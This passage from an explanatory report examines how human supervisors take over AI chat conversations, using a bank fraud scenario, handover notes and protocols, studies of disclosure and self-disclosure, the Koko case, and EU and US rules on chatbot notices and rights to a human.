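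Separating what the system recorded from what the agent believed can reduce this risk. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper about coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, gives an example of a note divided this way. One part comes from the software's records, such as which file changed and which test failed, and the other contains the previous agent's account of the problem and what it was unsure about. The bank's note could be divided the same way.

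| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pay £2,400 to a new payee | Customer's first message |
| State of the payment | Prepared, not sent, on hold since 10:02 | Payment system |
| Reason for the takeover | Customer wrote that a man on the phone is telling them to hurry | Customer's latest message |
| Still unknown | Who the man is and whether the customer has met him | Agent's notes |
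| Agent's opinion | Probably a builder's deposit | Agent's notes, unchecked |

Any short version of the conversation leaves something out. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests three kinds of short version in tasks where one AI model continues another's work: the last part of the transcript, a prose summary, and a structured list of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. The last part of the transcript could omit why the customer came to the bank, and a list could omit the fear in their messages. If each entry in the note links to the message behind it, the supervisor can check the original wording where it matters.

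The fourth step is to tell the supervisor what set off the alarm. The note should not give a conclusion such as "suspected fraud", which would be wrong if the man is the builder and could make the supervisor treat an honest customer as a victim. Participants in the Department for Transport's study rarely checked their mirrors after a takeover request, and the researchers suggest that clearer details about the request would help people understand what is happening on the road sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that warnings that showed where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, though they might help drivers respond better. A supervisor who knows the reason for the alarm may also take as long to reply but ask a better first question.

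In the fifth step, the supervisor confirms that they are now responsible. At respond.io, a person could once take over a chat while the system still listed it under the AI agent. Colleagues who saw the list might think nobody had stepped in, or two of them might start replying at once. The supervisor should have to accept the conversation, and colleagues should be able to see that they have. The clinicians who phoned Sona's users did this by marking each alert as taken. If the bank's fraud team decides about the payment while the supervisor talks to the customer, the record should name one person for each job.

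Finally, the supervisor writes a first message, which should show that they know what has happened, however they introduce themselves. "How can I help?" makes the customer start again while the man on the phone repeats that time is running out. A supervisor who writes "The £2,400 has not left your account. Have you met the person you are paying?" reassures the customer about the money and asks for a fact that isn't in the transcript. The customer can also answer that question in one word if the man is listening. A supervisor who is still reading can send a short request to wait, as the worker on Taobao did.

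### What protocols and products pass on

Each product records these steps in its own way, which makes it hard to pass a conversation between different companies' software or to find out later who decided what. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a shared format in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. It includes standard messages for assigning and accepting a task, handing it off, pausing and resuming an agent, and overriding its work. Each accepted message goes into a log that nobody can edit. If someone reverses a decision, the software adds a correction and keeps the original entry. The software must also change a task's state and record the change in a single operation, so a conversation could not pass to a supervisor without being recorded.

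The protocol also has a message called a whisper, but it works in the opposite direction from UltraCart's. The agent asks a person a narrow question, such as whether to refund or replace an item, with a deadline and a default answer if nobody responds. At the bank, the default should be to keep holding the payment. An operator that uses both products would need to distinguish between the two meanings of "whisper".

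CHAP is still a draft. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests. This is evidence that systems can exchange these records, but not that supervisors make better decisions with them. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

Current products mostly pass on context to the person taking over. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) describe three examples in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. Microsoft's Copilot Studio gives the human representative the conversation history and relevant information the agent has stored. Intercom lets an operator add an AI-generated summary of what its agent, Fin, has already tried. When Salesforce's Agentforce escalates an email conversation, the person continues in the same thread with the whole history. According to Zhu and colleagues,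 none of these features tests whether the person has understood what they received.

Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which people taking over must explain the task and identify the open questions before anyone relies on them. They designed it for teams that take over complex AI-supported work and tried it only on imagined cases. A chat supervisor would need something much shorter, such as the on-screen question "What must not happen yet?" The bank's supervisor could answer "the payment" in a few seconds. The question would catch someone who had read nothing, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a correct answer doesn't prove full understanding. If every takeover used the same question, supervisors would soon answer it from habit, like the plant workers who copied down readings without noticing them.

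### Giving the conversation back

After many takeovers, the supervisor doesn't need to hand the conversation back to the agent. On Taobao, the supervisor finished every chat they took over, which spared customers a second change. Handing the conversation back makes sense when the reason for the takeover is gone and the agent can do the remaining work well. For example, if the man turns out to be the builder and the customer then asks how to download a statement, the agent can help.

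The possible saving in staff time has to outweigh the risk of a second takeover. Suppose the supervisor would need four minutes to finish the conversation. If they return it to the agent and the agent fails, they must spend two minutes catching up and four minutes finishing it, with a customer who has now changed helpers three times. If the bank considers the customer's annoyance as bad as losing 14 minutes of staff time, a failed return is as bad as losing 20 minutes. Returning the conversation is then worthwhile only if the agent's chance of failing is below 20 percent (4/20). The limit should be far lower if a failure could send the £2,400 to a thief.

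A supervisor could hand a conversation back to the AI in the same order that remote drivers hand back a car. The experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described how a person guides the car to a safe state and then asks it to drive itself. One expert stressed that the car has to signal that self-driving is available again. The person keeps watching until both sides disconnect. The bank's supervisor could finish or cancel the payment, check that the agent has received their notes, and read its first few replies before leaving.

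The agent has the transcript, but the supervisor may have made decisions elsewhere, such as in a phone call with the fraud team. The note for the return should therefore include:

- what the supervisor decided and why
- whether the payment has gone, is on hold or no longer exists
- anything the supervisor promised, such as a call before 4 pm
- what the agent must not do, and who can lift the restriction
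- any earlier statement by the agent that was wrong

If the supervisor changed one of the agent's replies, the handback also needs to include whether the supervisor disagreed with the agent's decision or only with its wording. Otherwise, the agent could treat a reversed decision as a change of tone and offer again to send a payment the supervisor had rejected. CHAP has an optional field for this.

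Restrictions need particularly clear wording. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies simulated office tasks in which one AI model chooses an action from another's handover note, without seeing the full policy. Under the basic rules of the test, the model should hold back if the note contains an explicit block or a duty to check for approval, but a caveat alone doesn't stop it. By that standard, the bank's agent could still complete the payment if the note said "The customer may be under pressure", but not if it said "Do not send this payment until the fraud team approves it".

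A model can overlook or misapply even a clear instruction, so the bank should keep the block in the payment system until an authorised person removes it, whatever the note contains. The monitoring software also needs a record of the takeover. If it treats the old remark about hurrying as new, it will alert the supervisor again immediately. If it clears the whole history, it may fail to flag the customer's next message, "He's rung again."

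## Whether to tell the user that a person has stepped in

The supervisor's first message to the bank's customer can say that a person is now writing, or it can leave the customer to assume that the AI agent still is. The bank must also decide whether to tell customers at the start that the agent is an AI, and whether to tell them that staff may read and join the conversation. An operator can disclose one of these facts without disclosing the others. The company behind the chatbot Lisa, for example, told customers that the chatbot was automated but did not mention its staff until Gnewuch and colleagues ran their experiment.

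### Saying that the agent is an AI

Most research on disclosure concerns only whether users know they are talking to a machine. Companies have had reason to worry about telling them. In a field experiment by Luo and colleagues, purchases fell by 79.7 percent when voice bots identified themselves at the start of the conversation (cited in van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024, *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*).

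Their own experiment found much less. They had 194 people sort out a problem with a food order by chatting to either "Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat" or "Sara from Yummy to Eat". The chatbot label made no significant difference to whether people thought they were dealing with a machine, how human Sara seemed or how much they felt they were in someone's company. Perhaps people had already guessed, or didn't notice the word "chatbot". In earlier interviews that van der Goot and colleagues describe, some users had missed such notices.

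The effect of disclosure also depends on the situation. *Trust me, I'm a bot*, by Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, reports two experiments with simulated chats. When the service was very important to customers, learning that the agent was a chatbot lowered their trust, which made them less likely to stay with the company. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, the same information made them more likely to stay. Mozafari and colleagues attribute this to people looking for a cause when something goes wrong and finding one in the chatbot's limits.

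Many takeovers follow a failure of this kind, so it may help if a supervisor who apologises also says that a machine gave the earlier answers. This is an inference, because none of those experiments included a takeover.

### Telling customers about the people behind the chatbot

In Gnewuch and colleagues' field experiment at the telecommunications company, employees actually stepped in. Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. One group saw a notice at the start of the chat, one saw a notice whenever an employee stepped in, one saw both, and one saw neither.

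The notice at the start came at the end of Lisa's welcome message: "If I don't know the answer to your question ..." The notice at step-in read: "One moment, please. Unfortunately, I don't know the answer to your question ..." Customers who weren't due to see this notice got a vaguer message when an employee stepped in: "One moment, please. Currently looking for an answer to your question."

In 60.8 percent of chats, Lisa's confidence fell to the 0.95 cut-off or below at least once, which brought in an employee. Not all of these were takeovers, since some employees only approved a suggested reply.

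| Average per group | No notice | Notice at the start | Notice at step-in | Both notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,179 | 2,326 | 2,110 | 2,351 |
| Words per customer message | 7.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Share of function words | 35.0% | 39.9% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| Staff replies per chat | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Staff response time per chat | 0.64 min | 0.88 min | 0.90 min | 1.05 min |

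The researchers combined message length, complexity and the share of function words (such as "the", "and" and "my", which people tend to leave out of keyword searches) into one measure of how far customers wrote as they would to a person. On a standardised scale, the notice at the start raised this measure by 0.143 and the notice at step-in raised it by 0.066. Showing both notices had no effect beyond the sum of the two.

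When customers wrote more naturally, employees had to step in more often, which meant more work for staff (standardised coefficient 0.380). Lisa's software had to match each message to a known type of request, and Gnewuch and colleagues argue that it did this better with "wrong bill" than with a greeting and two polite sentences about a bill.

The researchers assigned the notices at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the notices increased the workload. It is weaker evidence that writing style was the reason, because they didn't randomise style, and a customer with a difficult problem may write more and need more help from staff. The notice at step-in also raised the number of staff replies by 38 percent but barely lengthened customers' messages. The statistical model assumed that the notices affected workload only through style, so it could not detect other effects, such as customers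 asking more questions once they knew a person was there.

In a further analysis, customers changed their style more when they saw the step-in notice more often. But they saw it each time an employee stepped in, and longer messages made that more likely, so the change in style may have led to more notices rather than the reverse.

The notices also made chats about a minute longer, and Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38 to 70 percent. Customers who saw the notice at the start used slightly more negative language. They were also more likely to ask for an employee, though only 3.3 percent of all chats contained such a request. The company solved customers' problems about equally well in all four groups, so the extra work doesn't seem to have improved the answers.

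The main outcomes were writing style and staff workload. Nobody asked these customers how much they trusted Lisa or the company, so the experiment can't show whether telling them about a takeover raises or lowers trust.

The workload result also reflects the limits of older chatbots. Agents built on large language models handle full sentences far better than Lisa did, so a polite customer is much less likely to cause a handover today. Gnewuch and colleagues expected the effect on workload to fade as chatbots improved. The change in how people write may last longer because it depends on the customer rather than the software.

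### Trying to make a good impression

To find out why customers wrote differently, Gnewuch and colleagues ran an online experiment with 288 people, who thought they were testing a new customer service platform. Everyone had the same problem, an unexpectedly high phone bill, and saw the same combinations of notices. This time no employees were involved. After the notice that a person had stepped in, the software waited 50 seconds before replying, to imitate a person.

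Participants who saw no notice wrote an average of 7.1 words per message. The average was 9.0 with a notice at the start, 10.6 with a notice when the person stepped in, and 12.3 with both. In this experiment, the later notice also had a larger effect on the combined measure of style (0.222) than the notice at the start (0.177).

After the chat, participants rated how concerned they had been about making a good impression. The average was 2.74 out of 7 without a notice and between 3.51 and 3.66 in the three groups that received one or two notices. Two notices caused no more concern than one. People who were more concerned also wrote in a more human-oriented style, and the researchers estimate that this concern accounts for roughly a third of each notice's effect on style. They call the mediation complete for the notice at the start because the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant,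 but that remainder was larger than the part explained by concern.

The researchers ran another experiment with 410 people to check whether the notices had worked by making the chatbot sound incompetent. They replaced "If I don't know the answer" with neutral wording such as "If the situation requires". The change made no significant difference to how people wrote.

People who saw only the step-in notice believed a human had been involved, averaging 5.36 out of 7. But when asked who they had been talking to, on a scale from 1 (a chatbot) to 7 (a human employee), they averaged 3.16. They seem to have pictured a person helping the chatbot, not replacing it. An operator that wants users to know whose words they are reading should probably put a name on every message instead of relying on one announcement.

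A notice at the start is even less clear about who is answering, because users know that a person might step in but can't tell whether one has. In the researchers' test with recorded chats, people who saw only that notice averaged 3.76 out of 7 when asked whether a human had been involved, and their answers varied widely.

Most participants in the online experiment said they would want to know if a human was involved. Participants also said they would feel fooled and lose trust in a company that deliberately hid this from them. They were imagining this discovery, and reactions to a real one may depend on whether the hidden employee helped the user.

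### Do people tell a machine more?

If people want to impress a human reader, they may also hide things from one. In the best-known evidence, a 2014 study led by Gale Lucas, an animated figure on a screen interviewed people about their mental health. According to USC Today, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

*It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, explains how the researchers separated what people believed from what was true. They told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer, and others that a person in another room controlled it like a puppet. Independently of this, either software or a hidden person actually controlled it. The analysis covers 154 of the 239 people recruited, because the researchers left out sessions where participants didn't believe what they had been told or where the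 hidden operator had learned what they were told.

Participants who thought they were talking to a computer scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who thought a person was in control. They also made less effort to present themselves well (56.3 against 59.8). Both differences are modest. The paper gives the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about half that. Whether a person was really in control made no significant difference to either score. One participant who knew about the observers said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

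Later studies don't show that people are always more open with machines. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to answer averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor over chat and 3.85 with a chatbot, and people felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

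The comparison closest to a takeover, between the doctor in a chat window and the chatbot, showed no statistically significant difference. That result is hard to interpret because many people in the doctor group apparently didn't believe they were chatting with a doctor. When participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, the doctor group averaged 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

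Other results are mixed. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), an overview of research on conversational software, cites a study in which people were more likely to reveal shame to a voice without a body than to a human interviewer, but it also notes that some people fear judgement from the chatbot. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* mentions earlier work in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), 114 people across three experiments answered personal questions from a human, a robot and a smart speaker. The topics they chose didn't differ significantly between the three, according to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025).

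Part of the explanation may be that people differ. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 1,894 people rated how comfortable they would be sharing with an AI or with another person, and on average they preferred the AI. Those who then chose to talk to the AI saw it as much less judgemental than a person and better at keeping things confidential. Those who chose a person saw the two as equally non-judgemental, and people as better at keeping things confidential.

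### Why a hidden takeover is a privacy matter

A hidden takeover most affects the people who preferred the AI because it wouldn't judge them or pass on what they said. They chose who would hear their story, and the operator replaces that listener with a person without telling them.

Some of the people Gratch and colleagues interviewed believed they were alone with a computer, while a person in another room chose its questions and reactions. Their fear of judgement depended on what they believed, so it stayed low even though a person was involved. A user in a hidden takeover is in much the same position, and may therefore tell a supervisor things they would never knowingly have told a person.

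The privacy problem remains even if people are, on average, no more open with machines than with other people. Someone who would tell a stranger as much as they tell an AI may still object to a stranger reading the conversation, just as someone with nothing embarrassing in their letters may object to a neighbour opening them.

Ideally, the supervisor reads the conversation or a summary of it before stepping in, so they already know what the user told the agent before the user learns of the takeover. Only a notice at the start lets the user decide what to say knowing that a person might read it. The same is true when supervisors read live transcripts and never step in, as many do.

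The notice at the start will lead some users to say less. If one of them is at risk of suicide, nobody may learn of the danger, as with the policy on calling emergency services. But an operator that leaves the notice out to keep people talking is obtaining their secrets through a false belief, and they may stop trusting it altogether once they find out.

### Koko, where the AI was behind the person

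In October 2022 Koko, a mental health service whose users answer each other's requests for support, tried the reverse by bringing AI into conversations between people. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), a repost of an NBC News report, describes people who logged in expecting to swap messages with an anonymous volunteer. During the experiment, helpers could have GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, draft a reply, which they could edit, send or reject.

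About 4,000 people received such replies. The company's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times had halved. But Morris said the approach failed once "people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and told them only afterwards.

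Morris disputed this in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that Koko had explained the arrangement when users signed up and that each AI-assisted message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He said the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team. New Scientist changed its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include the note. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* gives a somewhat different account, in which the company's leaders found that users could often tell when a reply came from a bot and disliked it once they knew.

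Even if every message carried the note, critics still objected over consent, because recipients learned that a reply involved AI only when it arrived. No ethics board had reviewed the experiment, and Morris told New Scientist that it was exempt from informed consent. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that a service trying something new on people in a vulnerable state should "overly disclose" what it is doing. After the criticism, Koko's clinical advisers met to discuss rules for future experiments, including approval by an ethics board, according to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*.

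Recipients can rate a message highly and still not want it to come from an AI. National Geographic reports that when Koko offered users a choice about having AI involved, most opted out. A later controlled experiment, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, similarly found that AI-written replies made people feel closer to their partner than human-written ones did, but only when the researchers labelled the replies as human.

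Koko is only a related case, because in a hidden takeover a person writes under the AI's name. It does show that an operator can publish a notice and still face a dispute about whether anyone understood it. The experiment on closeness suggests that a supervisor who comforts someone under the agent's name may do less good than one who says they are a person. That would fit the Shout volunteer's belief that some texters hold on because they don't want to let another person down.

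### The case for hiding a takeover

A supervisor can keep a conversation continuous while being open about who they are, because continuity comes mostly from knowing what has already happened. This weakens the defence that hidden takeovers give the user one continuous conversation. The interviews by van der Goot and colleagues offer that defence some support, since their eight participants cared about willingness to help and a friendly tone, whether or not the helper was artificial. But if users really don't mind who is helping them, the operator also has little to lose by telling them.

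A stronger argument against telling the user is that an announcement can disrupt a delicate moment. The bank's customer may panic when a stranger appears, or the man on the phone may hear that staff are involved and tell the customer to end the chat. Someone in distress may leave because they didn't want to talk to a person. These risks are real, though nobody has measured them, and they are good reasons to word the announcement carefully and sometimes to leave out *why* the person has joined. They are weaker reasons to pretend that nobody has joined, since the customer may only listen to the warning if they know it comes from the bank's staff.

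The experiment with Lisa supports the argument about workload, since the notices increased the number of staff replies by 38 to 70 percent. Newer software should reduce that extra work. Some of the work an operator would still avoid by leaving out the notices would be replies to customers who would have asked for a person if they had known there was one. An operator may have good reasons to ration its staff's time, but it can do so openly by telling customers how long they will have to wait.

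Hiding the person also becomes difficult once the user asks. On Taobao, doubt about who was answering was one trigger for the frustration alarm, so some customers were already wondering whether they were talking to a person when a worker took over. If a customer asks "Are you a real person?", a worker writing under the agent's name has to reveal the takeover, dodge the question or lie. Lisa's message about "currently looking for an answer" was a mild dodge. A lie would be much harder to defend, and the worker would have to tell it personally, possibly many times a week.

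### The case against it

The main objection is that users haven't consented to a person reading and answering their messages. An operator can reply that they have, if it told them at the start that staff might do so. Gnewuch and colleagues compare such a notice with the announcement that a company may monitor or record a phone call. This is a reasonable defence of letting staff read messages if users saw and understood the notice, but many won't have. Several of Sona's users were surprised when a clinician called, though some of them remembered reading that it might happen.

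A general notice does less to justify hiding who is speaking at a particular moment. Someone who knows that an office has security cameras has accepted that a guard may see them, but not that the guard may email them in a colleague's name.

Hidden takeovers can also give users false beliefs about what the AI can do. Suppose a supervisor quietly notices the fraud and saves the £2,400. The customer may conclude that the bank's agent is good at catching fraudsters and trust it with the next payment, when no supervisor is watching. If the supervisor makes a mistake instead, the customer may blame the agent. One conversation about a missing voucher may not change much, but that is harder to assume about a payment the customer will remember for years. Separate evidence is needed on whether hidden takeovers change how much customers later rely on the AI, because the experiment with Lisa didn't follow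 them beyond the chat.

An operator that hides takeovers risks losing business if users find out. Even if it expects few users to do so, every current and former supervisor knows the secret, and one news story would expose all the takeovers at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that hiding a takeover saves 50p, that the operator does it 10,000 times a year and that a public scandal would cost £200,000 in lost business. The operator saves £5,000 a year, so hiding takeovers pays only if the chance of a scandal is below 2.5 percent a year. A larger saving or a smaller scandal would raise that threshold. The calculation also leaves out users' interest in knowing who reads their messages, which they have even if they never learn of a takeover.

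On balance, the operator should tell users at the start that staff may read the conversation and join it, and should tell them again when someone does. The arguments for secrecy mostly justify careful wording or a short delay in telling users. The evidence doesn't show that openness increases trust, so the main reasons for telling users are consent and the danger of misleading them about the AI. The law may also require some of these notices, depending on the place and the service.

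### Wording the notice

A good notice tells the user who is answering, what that person already knows and what will happen next. The untested samples below apply this to three situations.

| Situation | At the start | When the person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service failure | "I'm an automated assistant. Our staff may read this chat and take over if I can't help." | "I'm Dana from the refunds team, and I've taken over from the automated assistant. I've read your messages and I'm checking the service fee now." |
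| Suspected fraud | "I'm the bank's automated assistant. Staff may read this chat and pause a payment to check it." | "I'm Priya, and I work for the bank. I'm answering now instead of the automated assistant. Your payment is on hold. To check who I am, call the number on the back of your card." |
| Crisis | "I'm an AI, not a person. If you seem to be in danger, a counsellor may read this chat and offer to join." | "I'm Sam, a counsellor and a real person. I've read what you wrote, so you don't need to explain it again. Would you like to talk to me here?" |

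In an ordinary failure, the notice can be short. It should make clear that the earlier answers came from a machine, which may help the customer forgive them, and that the customer doesn't need to start again. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest reducing the pressure to impress the new reader by telling customers that they can write as they would to a robot and staff won't mind. They also suggest limiting message length. A limit might have helped Lisa's software, but with a modern agent it could cut detail that a supervisor needs.

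The fraud notice has to work even if the man on the phone hears it. It doesn't mention fraud, because he might change his story and because he may turn out to be the builder. Priya's name and employer don't prove who she is, since a fraudster could give both, but the customer can check by calling a number they already have. Priya should never ask for a password or tell the customer to move money, and the bank can say so in its opening notice, before anyone is pressing the customer to hurry.

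In a crisis, the user may have chosen the AI because it wasn't a person, so Sam asks before carrying on. If the user says no, the AI can keep talking to them, but the operator must be honest about whether Sam is still reading. Sam shouldn't promise complete confidentiality if the service sometimes calls the police or an ambulance. The word "counsellor" on the screen could endanger someone who shares a phone with a violent partner, so Sam could appear as "a member of our team" and explain more once the user says it is safe.

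If the supervisor only edits the agent's reply or privately sends the agent an instruction, announcing that a person has taken over would overstate the person's role. The message could instead carry a label like Koko's note, such as "A member of staff helped to write this reply". When the supervisor has made an important decision, the user should be told what it was, as in "A member of staff has paused this payment".

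The user also needs to know when the person leaves. Otherwise, the bank's customer might ask the agent whether it is now safe to pay and think the answer came from Priya. A message such as "Priya has left the chat, and you're talking to the automated assistant again" would prevent that. The bank should add that nobody is reading the chat any more only if that is true.

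## What the law requires operators to say and offer

Disclosure laws are mostly meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person. The main European and American rules barely address the opposite mistake, which happens when a person takes over a chat without the user knowing. These rules still affect how an operator runs a takeover, because they cover what users must be told at the start, when users can insist on a person, and who may read the chat.

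### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest of these duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must design them to make clear that an AI is answering, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the grace period for older systems, which ran until 2 December, covered adding machine-readable marks to generated content but not the notice for users.

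A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A bank that commissions its own chatbot is therefore a provider, but if it uses a vendor's product under the vendor's name, the vendor is generally the provider and must build in the notice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) come closest to discussing takeovers. They aren't binding, but national authorities will use them when enforcing the Act. Under them, an operator can't omit the notice just because a person might step in. If a chat mixes AI-generated and human replies, the AI-generated ones need disclosure unless a person who is the user's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. A chatbot that worked like Lisa would probably need the notice even for replies an employee had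 approved, since customers thought of Lisa as their contact.

Neither Article 50 nor the guidelines require a person who writes under the AI's name to say so. Under the guidelines, an AI system should disclose what it is when a user asks, but there is no matching rule for a person. A customer who credits the AI with a supervisor's good judgement will trust and rely on it too much. A hidden takeover can therefore comply with Article 50 while working against its purpose, which the guidelines describe as helping people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust.

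The guidelines are more useful for the point when the AI resumes the conversation. They say that one prominent notice is usually enough, but that reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice and complaints, or where users may be in distress. For voice calls, they suggest reminders after an interruption or a change in the AI's role. When the bank's supervisor leaves and the agent resumes, the customer should therefore be told again that an AI is answering. The guidelines also say that the word "assistant" alone is too vague and that a notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough.

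Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

EU consumer law may partly fill the gap on hidden takeovers. According to the guidelines, a separate directive prohibits misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a service. A regulator could argue that passing off a person's reply as the AI's misleads consumers in this way, but would also have to show that the deception was likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy something.

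Chatbot laws in the United States vary by state. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reported in October 2026 that legislators in 37 states had introduced more than 120 chatbot bills, and that few if any of the laws already passed focused on customer service. California had just signed one that does, AB 1609 (Slashdot, *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers*, 2026). The table lists some of the main disclosure rules.

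| Rule | In force | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | July 2019 | Not hide that an account is automated in order to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended | May 2025 | Tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI if they clearly ask |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Tell consumers who might otherwise think that they are dealing with a person |
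| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Say at the start, and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human |
| California's AB 1609 | January 2027 | Say clearly that a customer service chatbot is artificial, and never present it as human |

These duties concern the AI, and none requires a person who has taken over from it to say so. In Utah, for example, a customer who asks whether they are talking to a person or an AI must be told if an AI is answering. The disclosure rule doesn't cover a supervisor who is answering as the AI.

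Some of the rules could lead to false statements during a takeover. If a counsellor takes over a long conversation with a companion chatbot in New York, the software may still send its three-hourly reminder that no human is there. The operator should pause these reminders while a person is answering and restart them when the chatbot resumes.

Frequent takeovers may also weaken the duty to disclose the AI. California's bot law covers accounts where all or nearly all of the activity is automated. If employees write a third of the replies, the operator could argue that the law doesn't apply, even though customers then have more reason to be confused about who is answering.

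Colorado passed a law on conversational AI in 2026, and its draft rules of 6 October would take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026) objects in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind anyone later, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

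### Offering a way to reach a person

In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to give customers a way to contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. A German consumer association complained that Amazon didn't show a telephone number before customers ordered. In 2019, the Court of Justice ruled that the directive lets traders use other channels, such as online chat or a call-back, if customers can find them easily and use them to communicate quickly and efficiently.

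The ruling gives limited support to chatbots because the Court was considering ways to contact a company, not whether software could replace its staff. The EU has since amended the directive, and since May 2022 traders have had to provide both a telephone number and an email address. Any other channels they offer must also be quick and efficient. But the directive contains no general right to have a person answer.

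Banks are under a more specific rule, a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, which EU countries had to apply from 19 June 2026. It gives consumers a right to human intervention when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. They can request it before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A customer who already has an account and is worried about a £2,400 payment would have to rely on the right to request it afterwards, and the bank could dispute whether the case is justified.

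The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a narrower right. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, the person can generally contest it and ask for a human to step in. Most failed chats don't involve such a decision.

California's AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, goes further than the EU's general consumer law. It covers private companies with gross annual revenue above $500 million that offer a customer service chatbot to people in the state, by telephone or online (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). When a customer asks for a person, the company must try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes or else book an appointment (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*). Slashdot reports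 that the appointment must be arranged within one business day. Local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

A well-staffed operator should find the 15-minute limit easy to meet. In the earlier example, where 20 conversations an hour take six minutes each, about one customer in 850 would wait longer than 15 minutes with four supervisors, and about one in 27 with three. But 15 minutes is much too long for someone about to send money to a fraudster, so the limit is a poor target for urgent takeovers.

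New York City has proposed a rule that would make it a deceptive practice for any company doing business there not to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Sundaram reports that companies would also have to offer customers the option of talking to a person, and avoid repeatedly sending them to menus that don't answer their question. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and later violations. The city set a public hearing for 19 November 2026. The start date depends partly on how many comments the city receives, and companies would then have a transition period.

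The proposal covers systems in which technology produces "substantially all" of the communication. An operator whose staff write many of the replies might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it, as it might under California's bot law.

Most of these rights apply only if the user makes a request, so they offer little protection to someone like the bank's customer, who may never make one.

A right to reach a person makes a hidden takeover harder to justify when the user has asked for a person. If a customer in California types "I want a human" and a supervisor starts answering under the chatbot's name, the customer can't tell that the company has met the request. They will probably ask again, and the company may struggle to prove that it made a good-faith effort.

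### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the bank's agent. It might cover an app like Sona or a general assistant that people use for company.

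Before an operator lets a companion chatbot talk to users, it must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. As part of that protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

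New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Under both laws, the operator can simply refer the user, without having a counsellor who can join the conversation or providing a warm transfer.

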